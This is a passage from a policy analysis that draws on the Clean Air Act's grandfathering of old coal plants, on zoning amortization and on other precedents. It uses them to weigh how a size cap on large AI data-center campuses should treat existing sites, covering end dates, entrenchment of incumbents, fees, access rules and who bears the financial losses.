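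### Old coal plants under the Clean Air Act

When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, it told the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set emission standards for new power plants and left existing ones mostly to the states. Varadarajan (2003), in *Billboards and Big Utilities*, gives three reasons for this besides politics. Adding pollution controls to an old plant costs more than building them into a new one, and owners might have claimed that sudden new standards took their property. Legislators also assumed that the existing plants would close on their own, because utilities typically built plants to last 30 to 40 years.

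By the mid-1970s, many regions still failed the national air quality standards. Congress responded in 1977 with New Source Review, a permit process for new plants and for old ones that underwent a major modification. A new coal boiler now effectively needed a scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from the exhaust and could cost $25 million to $150 million for a 100 MW boiler. An old boiler could run without one as long as its owner left it substantially unchanged. Congress expected this exemption to fade. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that Senator Howard Baker thought most of the 200 coal plants then more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years.

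Bialek and colleagues found that more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. Those boilers were by then at least 41 years old, while lawmakers had assumed a working life of about 30. Most of the exempt boilers eventually closed, which ended their exemptions, but many stayed exempt far longer than Congress had planned.

In the early 1980s it became feasible to refurbish an aging plant and preserve its efficiency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air*. From 1989 to 2000, owners retired only about 2,300 of some 300,000 MW of coal capacity. They also ran the rest harder, raising average output from 59% to 71% of the maximum. According to court documents cited by Bialek and colleagues, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants were often or always out of service by the late 1980s. Between 1988 and 2000 the company replaced or redesigned parts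 of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the entire generating unit.

Besides the exemption, cost gave owners a reason to keep old plants. They had already paid for them, and Varadarajan cites an estimate that the plants could produce electricity for about 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 3 cents or more for a new gas plant, including construction. Some old plants would have run longer than forecast even without the exemption.

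### Repair or modification

New Source Review was supposed to end a plant's exemption whenever its owner rebuilt it, so whether a plant stayed exempt depended on what counted as a modification. The EPA had to exempt routine maintenance because otherwise repairing one leaky pipe could have triggered a full review. Utilities then spread out their refurbishments to fit them into routine maintenance schedules. The table lists four thresholds from the EPA's rules, as described by the Congressional Research Service and in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006).

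| Threshold | What would end the exemption | Effect on refurbishment |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate, 1975 | Any rise in maximum emissions per hour | Slight, because refurbishing made plants more reliable, not more powerful |
| Replacement cost, 1975 | New parts costing more than half as much as a new plant | Slight, because most projects cost far less |
| Annual emissions, after 1977 | An extra 40 tons a year of sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides | Potentially large, because a more reliable plant runs for more hours |
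| Annual spending, 2003 | Work costing more than 20% of the plant's capital cost in one year | Slight, because the threshold was so high |

The annual emissions test was the strongest, but it required a forecast of how much a plant would run after the work. In 1988 the EPA ruled that an overhaul by Wisconsin Electric needed a permit because the plant could emit more afterwards than it actually had before. A court upheld the agency's view that the work was not routine. In 1992 the agency nevertheless softened the test for utilities by comparing past emissions with projected ones and leaving out any increase due to growing demand.

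Large-scale enforcement began 22 years after Congress created the program, when the Justice Department filed seven lawsuits on November 3, 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality and Electricity* (2000). Some of the alleged violations were 15 to 20 years old, and the companies protested that the EPA was redefining work it had long tolerated. In August 2003 the agency tried to settle the dispute with the 20% rule in the table, which would have removed nearly all risk for existing plants. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in a case against Duke. Rabinowitsh writes in *Bringing New Source Review Back* that the case made the Court an arbiter of clean air policy.

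### What the exemption changed

Economic theory predicts that such exemptions delay retirement. In the simplest model in Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, an owner in a competitive market keeps a machine until

C(T) = NR,

where C(T) is the yearly cost of maintaining it at age T and NR is the net revenue it earns in a year. A standard for new machines alone makes replacements more expensive. Companies build fewer of them until the revenue from each machine rises enough to cover the extra cost. The old machines then earn more too, so it pays to maintain them for longer. If new machines are much cleaner than old ones, a stricter standard can even increase pollution for a time.

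Bialek and colleagues tested this on coal boilers by comparing exempt units with units subject to New Source Review, controlling for age, size, location and other sulfur rules. The exemption raised a boiler's chance of surviving another year by 1.5 percentage points. This cut the chance of retirement by 84% relative to the sample's average, which implies an average of about 1.8% a year. Exempt boilers also ran for nearly 800 more hours a year. Older boilers emitted 5.2 million short tons of sulfur dioxide in 1998, and would have emitted 1.6 million fewer without the exemption. Bialek and colleagues value the damage from the extra emissions at $65 billion, but they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the paper is still under revision for a journal. The effect was weaker in states with strict sulfur rules of their own, because an exemption from the federal rule was worth less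 there.

Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, modeled each owner's yearly choice to keep a boiler, replace it, add a scrubber or buy cleaner coal, and fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87% of the boilers were exempt from the federal standards for new plants. In his simulation of ending the exemption that year, owners scrapped about 350 more boilers in the first year, and emissions in 1995 were 60% lower than with the exemption.

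In a second simulation, Heutel kept the exemption and weakened the standard for new plants by 10%. Owners replaced more boilers, as expected, but emissions rose because much of the new investment went into coal boilers instead of cleaner oil or gas ones. Evidence that an exemption delays retirement therefore does not establish that it adds pollution. An older study surveyed by Stavins found that regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but that age had little measurable effect on emissions. Another study, of printing and paint factories, found that regulation had no significant effect on their age.

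Bushnell and Wolfram also found mixed evidence on retirement. Contrary to the theory, plants in strictly regulated areas were more likely to retire than those elsewhere. But these plants were much less likely to retire if the surrounding areas were also strict, presumably because a replacement nearby would have been expensive too. In this draft, Bushnell and Wolfram call the evidence "suggestive", which seems fair.

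Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, compared plants at risk of a lawsuit with plants that already had scrubbers and so had little to lose. They report that tougher enforcement reduced capital investment at the vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on emissions. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, found that emissions fell by about 10% at plants whose risk of being sued was one standard deviation higher. The emissions results are hard to reconcile, but both papers suggest that owners respond to the threat of losing an exemption, though they may do so by putting off work on the plant instead of closing it.

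### Whether the law needed the exemption

Defenders of the exemption argue that Congress could not have passed the law without it. Richard Revesz, a legal scholar and longtime critic of the exemption, accepts part of this. Harvey (2016) quotes him as calling it "a way to buy the support of existing sources" or at least to weaken their opposition. The summary of a panel on his book, *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), also traces the exemption to political compromises. Hsu (2006) recalls a fairness argument as well, that a democratic government should not change the rules in the middle of the game because doing so frustrates owners' expectations and discourages investment.

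The claim that the exemption was necessary to win the 1970 vote cannot be tested directly. It is plausible, because existing owners can organize against a law and the owners of plants not yet built cannot. Stavins adds that incumbents may want strict standards for newcomers, since these keep competitors out. But the same owners will defend the exemption once they have it. In 1998 two senators introduced bills to end it, one of which would have given old plants ten years to comply, and both bills failed. According to Oren's *Struggling for Context* (2016), Revesz and his co-author Jack Lienke see the exemption as the law's tragic flaw.

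Congress found another way to win over existing plants. In 1990 it created a trading program that eventually required nearly all power plants, old and new, to hold a permit for each ton of sulfur dioxide. Owners of existing plants received many permits free, based on the fuel they had burned from 1985 to 1987, and kept receiving them even if they closed the plant, so they had no reason to keep a boiler running just for the permits. This supports a narrower version of the defence, that existing owners may need a concession, but it doesn't have to be one they lose by retiring the plant. In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, Nash and Revesz (2007) similarly object to exemptions without significant limits, saying that they create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them.

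### Exemptions built to end

Zoning law started from the same expectation as the Clean Air Act, that exempted uses would eventually disappear. When a city reserves a district for housing, a factory already there becomes a nonconforming use, meaning it was lawful when it began but the new rule would forbid it. Cities usually let such uses continue but prohibited substantial alterations. According to Varadarajan, many prospered instead of disappearing, partly because the ban on new competitors gave them a local monopoly.

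Many municipalities then turned to amortization, which gives the owner a fixed period to recover the investment before the use must stop. The periods range from a few months or years for a billboard to 50 or 60 years for a very substantial building. Most American courts have accepted amortization if the period is reasonable. They judge this by weighing public benefit against private loss or by comparing the period with the owner's investment. One California court rejected a five-year period for a building with 21 years of useful life, and a minority of courts reject the method altogether. Varadarajan credits amortization with ending nonconforming uses in many cases and proposes adding it to the Clean Air Act.

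A later law can undo an end date. Between 1965 and 1978, states commonly removed billboards along major highways through amortization, which gave owners time to recover their investment before removal. In 1978 Congress required states to pay compensation even when owners had been given that time. The requirement hampered removal, and observers widely regarded it as a concession to the billboard lobby.

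Under the European Union's Large Combustion Plants Directive, operators could opt some old power plants out of new emission limits, but only for a limited time and a limited number of operating hours. Owners therefore had to decide when a plant was most worth running. Exempt American boilers had no limit on hours, and the more they ran, the more their owners saved on scrubbing.

### The data center moratoria of 2026

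American states have recently begun to restrict large data centers by pausing new construction. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide pause on July 14, 2026, according to Long and Webb (2026) in *'I wouldn't call it panic'*. The pause lasts up to a year and covers only new data centers of 50 MW or more, according to Tech Brew's *The data center alarm heard 'round the world*, so existing sites keep operating.

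A separate New York bill could apply to existing data centers. *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation that could impact existing facilities* (Burns, 2026) describes the bill, which is on hold during the pause and would require large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. It might also affect sites that use a lot of water for cooling. The bill would change how existing sites get their power but would not make them smaller.

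Maine's legislature passed a bill in April 2026 to suspend construction of data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027. IT Brew's *Maine's data center moratorium suspends large projects* notes that the bill did not cover existing sites, all of which were below 20 MW anyway. The hardest argument was over a planned data center in the town of Jay, which needed the jobs. Governor Janet Mills wanted an exception for it, and when legislators refused, she vetoed the bill. By mid-July lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, but only those in Maine and New York had reached a governor, and Long and Webb report that neither was signed. New York Governor Kathy Hochul acted by executive order instead.

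These measures respond mainly to worries about electricity, water and land, and none limits AI capability, so they are weak evidence about a facility cap. A state that wants to protect its grid can reasonably leave an existing data center alone, because the grid already supplies it. That reasoning doesn't apply for a government worried about very large training runs, because existing campuses are the sites best able to carry them out.

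### An end date for an AI campus

If the statute sets an end date, the exemption expires unless the owners win an extension. Old coal plants kept their exemption unless Congress passed a new law, so their owners only had to block one. Winning an extension is harder, though owners can succeed, as the billboard companies in effect did. The five-year renewable exemption suggested earlier for monitored campuses would have this advantage only if it lapsed whenever the regulator did nothing.

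Accelerators wear out or become obsolete much sooner than boilers, which favors the transition argument. Stavins expects exemptions to do the most harm where equipment lasts longest, and the evidence on cars supports him. Stricter American standards for new cars in 1981 reduced sales by 2 to 5% over five years, as people kept their old cars. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years, but by 1990 they were 4.5% lower than they would have been without the standards. Power plants last longer than cars, so the harmful phase could last decades for them.

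Even so, the ban on replacing hardware would bring the example campus under the cap only slowly. If 20% of the remaining accelerators failed each year, the campus would take about ten years to shrink to 100,000 H100-equivalents. It would take 22 years at 10% and between four and five at 40%. These rates are only illustrations, and owners would try to lower them. If no one may build another campus of this size, its accelerators earn more, and the owner can afford repairs that would otherwise not be worth the money. Owners may spend a lot on such repairs, as Duke did on its boilers.

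Better training methods could more than offset the loss of hardware. At the threefold annual gain in efficiency mentioned earlier, a campus that lost 20% of its hardware each year could still train a model of a given ability 2.4 times as fast as it could the year before.

The short life of accelerators helps end an exemption only if the exemption is tied to registered hardware. Buildings, substations and grid connections can last for decades, and an owner allowed to refill them with new chips would have an exemption that lasts as long as a coal plant's. Even replacing failed chips with identical ones would let the owner keep the campus running one part at a time, as utilities did with their boilers. An end date is therefore even more necessary in a law that permits such repairs.

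Tough enforcement of New Source Review discouraged investment in old power plants, including new equipment that could have made them more efficient. At an exempt AI campus, by contrast, new accelerators would add to the capacity that the cap is meant to limit. Lawmakers can therefore set a strict modification test with less fear of side effects, provided that it allows safety repairs and monitoring equipment.

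The freeze on H100-equivalents and back-end links proposed earlier would serve as such a test, because inspectors can check both against a register. The American tests failed where they depended on the purpose of a repair or on a forecast of future output. Courts in zoning cases also let a nonconforming business grow with demand, and campus owners would probably ask for similar treatment. Tech Brew reports that in July 2026 Meta raised the planned capacity of a Louisiana site already under construction from 2 to 5 GW. A statute should say plainly that any capacity added to an exempt site falls under the cap.

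A limit on total use, like Europe's limits on operating hours, would be less effective for AI than for pollution. Pollution builds up with every hour a plant runs, whereas the 15-day training run calculated earlier would take up less than 1% of a five-year exemption. A limit on all computing would eventually end the exemption but do little to make it safe before then. A separate limit on training would help more. For example, the owner might be allowed 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training a year, about what a site at the cap could perform. This would not slow any single run, but it would keep the campus's total training each year to about that of a site at the cap.

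The starting date needs as much care as the end date, because a company that expects an exemption for existing sites has a reason to build quickly. The 1970 Clean Air Act dealt with this by treating a plant as new if construction began after the EPA proposed a standard, even if it was not yet final. A facility cap could do the same by exempting only the accelerators operating on the day the government published the proposal. Any that the owner installed while the legislature debated would count toward the limit.

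## Whether an exemption entrenches the firms that built first

The starting date of an exemption also determines who receives it. If only sites running on that date may exceed the cap, their owners get that permission for free, and no new permissions can be created afterwards. A newcomer that wanted a million H100-equivalents in one place would have to buy or rent from one of these owners. How much power this gives the owners depends on how much a large site is worth and whether rivals can get access to one.

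### Why firms can prefer a limit on quantity

In 1975 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why polluting companies might prefer a limit on quantity to a tax. Take an industry of 100 competing firms, each selling 10 units at $100 with an average cost of $100, so that none earns more than a normal return. A tax raises everyone's costs, and the firms lose money until some of them close. Suppose the government instead tells each firm to sell 8 units and lets no new firm in. With a fifth less on the market, the price might rise to $120. Even if average cost rises to $105, each firm now earns

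(120 − 105) × 8 = $120.

The numbers are invented, but they show how a limit can raise profits in the way a cartel would, with the government enforcing it.

Buchanan and Tullock concluded that regulated firms prefer quantity limits and can press politicians for them, according to Yohe's comment on their article, *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*. Yohe also doubts that economists' usual preference for taxes is entirely justified. Main and Baird (1976), in a comment with the same title, found a mistake in a separate part of the argument, about two consumers who face equal quotas. Their correction does not affect the case of an industry closed to newcomers.

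A facility cap is a looser limit than the one in the example. It restricts the size of each site but not the number of sites, so new firms can still enter and the total supply of computing can still grow. An exempt owner gains an advantage only if a large site trains or serves models more cheaply or quickly than several small ones, and if rivals can't rent space there. In money,

yearly value of an exemption = capacity × the extra price users will pay for each unit at a large site.

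Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW site with Blackwell accelerators brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, the example campus would bring in about $24 billion a year. If users would pay 5% more to have their computing in one place, the exemption would be worth about $1.2 billion a year. If they would pay nothing extra, the exemption would save the owner only the cost of complying.

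### Owners, tenants and landlords

The table counts the sites in Epoch AI's series that were above 100,000 H100-equivalents on June 15, 2026. Entries after that date in that version of the series are projections.

| Owner of the hardware | Sites above the cap | H100-equivalents | Share | Users Epoch lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4 | 1,550,000 | 21% | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Google | 8 | 1,400,000 | 19% | None listed |
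| Meta | 4 | 1,300,000 | 18% | Meta |
| Amazon | 3 | 1,070,000 | 15% | Anthropic |
| SpaceXAI | 2 | 840,000 | 11% | Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Cursor |
| Oracle | 1 | 510,000 | 7% | OpenAI |
| Others | 4 | 650,000 | 9% | Alibaba, Anthropic, G42 |

Six American companies would hold about 91% of the exempt capacity in the series. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most advanced models, would hold none of it because they are tenants. Their position would depend on their contracts.

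Some campuses are leased, so an exemption could benefit the landlord as well as the tenant. Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America* describes a 921 MW campus near Richmond, Virginia, that belongs to QTS, a developer owned by the investment firm Blackstone. County permits name Meta and Microsoft as the main tenants. QTS also leases an 859 MW campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, to Microsoft. Blackstone's leases typically run for 15 to 20 years. A tenant with a fixed rent would keep the value of an exemption until its lease ended, but the landlord would soon charge a tenant on a short contract for it.

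An exemption for existing campuses would not cover a lease on an unbuilt one. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a deal ten times the size of the one-gigawatt example. If the cap took effect before construction, OpenAI would lose that plan, while rivals already using large campuses would keep them. The exemption would favor firms that finished building early, which may not be the firms that committed money early.

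Ownership of AI computing capacity was becoming more concentrated before anyone proposed an exemption. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

### Whether rivals need a large site

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much cheaper it is to train or serve a model at one large site than at ten small ones. Google's sites offer some indirect evidence. In mid-June its fourteen operating sites in Epoch's series held about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in total, but the largest had only about 310,000 and the average was 130,000. Google competes at the frontier without owning any of the five largest campuses. But it is building Goodnight, a site that Epoch expects to reach 2 million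 H100-equivalents in October 2027, so it evidently sees some benefit in size. Part of that benefit may come from cheap land or power and be unrelated to training.

Much of what developers do with accelerators, including serving models and running small experiments, fits comfortably under the cap. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between serving users and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most of the research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

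The advantage is therefore mostly in the last, largest training run. The example campus would finish the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP considered earlier more than four months before a single hall would. That is a long time in this market. David Bellamy, of the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A rival that could train across several small sites would make up some of that time.

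Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, even though their owner, SpaceXAI, makes a competing model. Epoch suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. The deal is good evidence that an owner will rent to a rival if the price is high enough, but few startups could pay that much.

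Smaller tenants can still look elsewhere, because the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. That may not last. The price of an hour on a GPU had already risen by about 30% by May 2026. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's capacity, grow a third faster than the total, and use about 80% within five years. Other tenants would then find it hard to rent capacity at an exempt campus, but also at most capped sites.

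### What the incumbents give up

If an exemption freezes a campus's capacity but its owner keeps growing elsewhere, the campus quickly becomes a small share of the owner's computing capacity. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after quadrupling its capacity in each of the previous two years. A campus of one million would have been 57% of that total. If OpenAI kept quadrupling its capacity by using capped sites, the same campus would be 14% of the total after one year and less than 4% after two, though it would still be the fastest place for a single training run.

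Aging hardware also helps newcomers. Epoch estimates that computing per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year. At that rate, if a large site made computing 10% cheaper, a rival could match it by buying accelerators five months later. This somewhat overstates the incumbent's disadvantage, because its old accelerators, like the old coal plants, are already paid for. And if the law allows replacement up to the frozen number of H100-equivalents, the incumbent can keep its hardware up to date.

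Better algorithms do less to help a newcomer catch up than they appear to, because the exempt owner can use the same methods on ten times the hardware. The newcomer catches up only if it has a better method that the exempt owner does not copy, or if customers stop caring about the difference between a good model and the best one.

How much advantage an existing campus keeps depends most on how the government treats it. A campus allowed to continue training under extra monitoring keeps the full advantage. One licensed only for inference keeps very little, since capped sites can serve models nearly as well. A campus split into halls or stripped down to the cap loses most or all of its advantage.

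### The argument over pacing in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing development of the most advanced models. The heads of several other large developers supported the call, but smaller companies objected that a slowdown would protect the leading firms. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told NPR (*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026) that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of labs with the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, feared that locked-out rivals would have to close or sell themselves to an incumbent.

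Other critics suspect Amodei's motive. The investor David Sacks accuses him of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily satisfy, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* likewise predicts that compliance costs would keep newcomers out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* draws an analogy to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for generic drugmakers.

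These arguments are all about slowing model development, so applying them to a facility cap is an inference. The complaint about compliance costs applies poorly, because the heaviest inspections would be at exempt campuses. Frosst's complaint applies better, because an exemption would preserve the differences in computing power between companies that he objects to, though Cohere would gain if its larger competitors had to shrink.

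Amodei answered such criticism in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and spare smaller ones. California's SB 53, for example, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He prefers a form of pacing that would slow the very best models without restraining those catching up, and he says this would hurt Anthropic's own business. This is a reasonable answer to Sacks, but it would count against an exemption for existing campuses, because an exemption would spare the leaders while the cap bound their challengers. Anthropic would be among the main beneficiaries as a tenant at New Carlisle and Colossus.

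A cap enacted by a legislature would at least avoid the antitrust dispute over agreements between competitors. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that competition lawyers have raised the same concern, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. With a statute, people could still suspect that the incumbents helped write it.

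### Countries with large sites and countries without

Of the 26 sites in the table, 24 are in the United States, one is in China and one is in Malaysia. Epoch AI covers American sites most thoroughly, but other estimates show a similar imbalance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of high-performance AI computing at about 75% in 2025 and the European Union's at less than 5%. Europe's major publicly reported sites together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle, and Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major site. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Huawei's Horinger site at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

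An exemption would turn this lead into a legal right. It would also shut out some countries that are close to joining the first group. Epoch expects a campus in the United Arab Emirates to grow from 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 to 2 million in 2028, and one at Sines in Portugal to grow from 32,000 to 470,000 by September 2027. An international cap that took effect before either expansion would hold both to 100,000.

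Renting computing power works less well for a government than for a company. A French developer might happily train in Indiana, but the French government would have to consider that Washington could cut off access during a dispute. It would also go without the tax revenue and the engineers that a campus in France would bring. The entrenchment of countries can therefore be serious even where the market for computing works well.

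The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same structure. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member must forgo nuclear weapons. In return, they may share in peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. India first tested a device in 1974, too late to qualify, and has never joined.

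The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for disarmament. States without weapons lost much of their leverage when members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and all five recognized nuclear powers still have their arsenals. But the treaty has kept most countries from building a bomb, so unequal rules can last when members think the alternative is worse. Countries without large AI sites may be harder to persuade, because the sites they would forgo are an ordinary commercial industry as well as a possible danger.

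A fairer agreement would set deadlines for countries with large sites to meet their obligations. A ban on replacing accelerators would gradually end the privilege, though the models trained in the meantime would preserve part of the lead.

### Slots, allowances and access

Airport slots are the closest parallel to an exemption for existing campuses, because they are also scarce rights that go to whoever came first. At many congested airports, an airline that uses a takeoff or landing slot at least 80% of the time keeps it for the next equivalent season. European rules reserve up to half of the unclaimed slots for new entrants, but few good ones become available because established airlines rarely give them up. When demand collapsed in 2020, some airlines flew nearly empty planes to protect their slots until regulators suspended the requirement.

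A use-it-or-lose-it rule would be worse for AI because it would reward owners for keeping accelerators busy, which is the opposite of what a cap is for. The threshold would also be hard to set. According to Epoch AI, large AI sites typically use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, so a threshold of 80% would catch many ordinary sites. Hoarding might be reduced by a narrower rule, under which capacity that had stood idle for a year would lose its exemption and leave the site for good.

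The European Union's carbon market is a precedent for taking back the windfall. In its early years, governments gave power companies most of their emission allowances for free. The companies raised electricity prices to reflect the allowances' market value and kept the extra revenue. Since 2013, most power generators have had to buy their allowances at auction. Auctioning leaves the limit on emissions unchanged, but the public receives the money.

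A government could auction the right to exceed the facility cap in the same way, or charge exempt owners an annual fee. In the example, a fee of $1.2 billion a year would remove the gain if users paid 5% more for a large site. An auction alone would not let newcomers in, because the companies that already hold the sites would probably be the richest bidders. The rules would also need to limit how much one company could buy. Permits should not be transferable to new campuses, because transfers would mean the exempt capacity never had to shrink.

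Access obligations deal with exclusion more directly. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors at regulated rates. Competitors won many customers this way, but the telephone companies fought over the rates in court for years. After a court rejected its rules in 2004, the regulator withdrew the most generous form of access, and entrants that had relied on it lost much of their business.

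Companies already rent out accelerators, so requiring a campus owner to do so should be easier than requiring a telephone company to share its network. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* lists more competition among computing providers as one of its three policy goals. The exemption could require a campus to offer, say, 30% of its capacity on published terms. That would be enough for a newcomer to serve models and do research, but its largest training run might need the whole site for two weeks. Letting more companies take turns using the whole site would help competition but make very large runs more common, which would be bad for safety. Any such run should therefore need the same approval as one by the owner.

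An expiry date makes the exemption less valuable without requiring a regulator to set rents. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent exemption worth $1.2 billion a year is worth $12 billion today, while a five-year one is worth about $4.5 billion. The owner would also have less reason to spend money defending a five-year exemption. An end date combined with an annual fee seems the best basic arrangement. Compulsory access is worth the extra trouble only if owners refuse to rent or favor their own developers.

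### Prices that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the hourly price of computing in one block of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the price of the same hardware spread over several sites. If the single block kept costing more after a cap took effect, that would show that size had become a scarce asset. The comparison needs similar chips and contract lengths, because the premium that Anthropic may be paying for Colossus could reflect a general shortage of computing.

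Sale prices would provide a check on whether the exemption entrenches early builders. If an exempt campus sold for more than its buildings, power connection and hardware would cost at capped sites, the difference would be the market's estimate of the exemption's value. A difference near zero would mean the critics' fear was exaggerated, at least for campuses.

Regulators should also record who asks to rent at exempt sites, who gets in, and on what terms. If access is open but prices are high, a fee would be the right remedy, but if owners refuse rivals that offered the going rate, compulsory access would be justified. Rising market shares for the incumbents would be weak evidence of entrenchment, because the five hyperscalers were gaining share without any cap. Better evidence would be a developer's published costs for training comparable models at one large site and at several small ones.

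## Investment at stake and who would bear the loss

A government that refuses to exempt existing campuses from the cap avoids entrenching their owners but imposes a loss on those owners. Other parties would share the loss, because companies now finance large campuses partly through bonds, leases and guarantees. How much each party loses depends on its contracts and on what the owner may still do with the site.

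### What a gigawatt campus costs

Epoch AI estimates that a site costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion, and land, buildings, cooling and power equipment for the other $12 billion. A year earlier the estimate was $44 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

In June, the research firm Bernstein priced a rack of 72 Rubin accelerators, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, at $9.1 million, 卜 reports in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* The accelerators and their attached memory made up about 55% of the price, and networking about 14%. Applying these shares to Epoch's $26 billion for hardware gives roughly $14 billion for accelerators and their attached memory, $4 billion for networking, and $8 billion for other processors, memory and storage.

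Such estimates change quickly. In October Bernstein cut its estimate of the price of a rack to $7.52 million, mainly because of new assumptions about memory and storage. It put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Bernstein counts the entire facility's power, and on that basis Epoch's figure is only about $30 billion. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost at $50 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*, but he was promoting a product that gets expensive sites running sooner.

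The largest builders are spending many times these sums. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their planned capital spending for 2026 as $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, though not all of it is for AI. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion. They increasingly borrow to fund the spending. They and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

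### How a reduction would pass through Hyperion's contracts

Technology companies used to pay for their data centers directly, but Meta formed a joint venture for Hyperion, its campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20% (Meta, 2025). The venture's $27 billion budget covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure, but not the accelerators, which Meta will presumably have to supply.

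A company set up to finance Meta's campus sold $27.3 billion of bonds. PIMCO bought about $18 billion of them and BlackRock more than $3 billion, according to Protos' *Meta’s AI bond just hit a record low as its stock soared*. The bonds run until 2049, but Meta has committed to rent the campus for only four years at a time, from June 2029. Bisnow notes that leases of this size usually last at least ten years. To make up for the short lease, Meta guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years.

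Under the guarantee that Perera (2026) describes in *THE CLOCKS ON ONE BUILDING*, if Meta leaves and certain conditions are met, it pays the difference between the property's value and a threshold. The threshold starts at about $28 billion and declines over time.

If a cap took effect in 2031 and Meta had to remove nine-tenths of its accelerators, it would immediately lose the value of those accelerators. It would also still owe rent until mid-2033, unless the lease excuses a tenant whom the law prevents from using the building as planned. The lease terms seem to favor the landlord on this kind of risk. According to *Study* (findvalue23), Meta must pay full rent even if construction is late, although it gets credits later.

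If Meta declines to renew its lease in 2033, the venture would look for another tenant or a buyer, but the size cap would apply to them too. If the guarantee's threshold has fallen to $25 billion by then and the campus sells for $8 billion, Meta could owe up to $17 billion, subject to the guarantee's conditions and payment limit. Blue Owl's investors would lose the profit they expected from later rents. The bondholders would lose money only if the guarantee does not apply, is too small or goes unpaid.

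The rating agency S&P concluded that the guarantee would repay the remaining debt in most plausible cases in which Meta leaves. A facility cap would strain the guarantee more than an ordinary departure because it would reduce the value of every large campus at once. Meta would have to honor the guarantee while losing money elsewhere, including at El Paso, where it has a similar arrangement. BlackRock owns 80% of the El Paso project (Stanciuc, 2026, *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre*).

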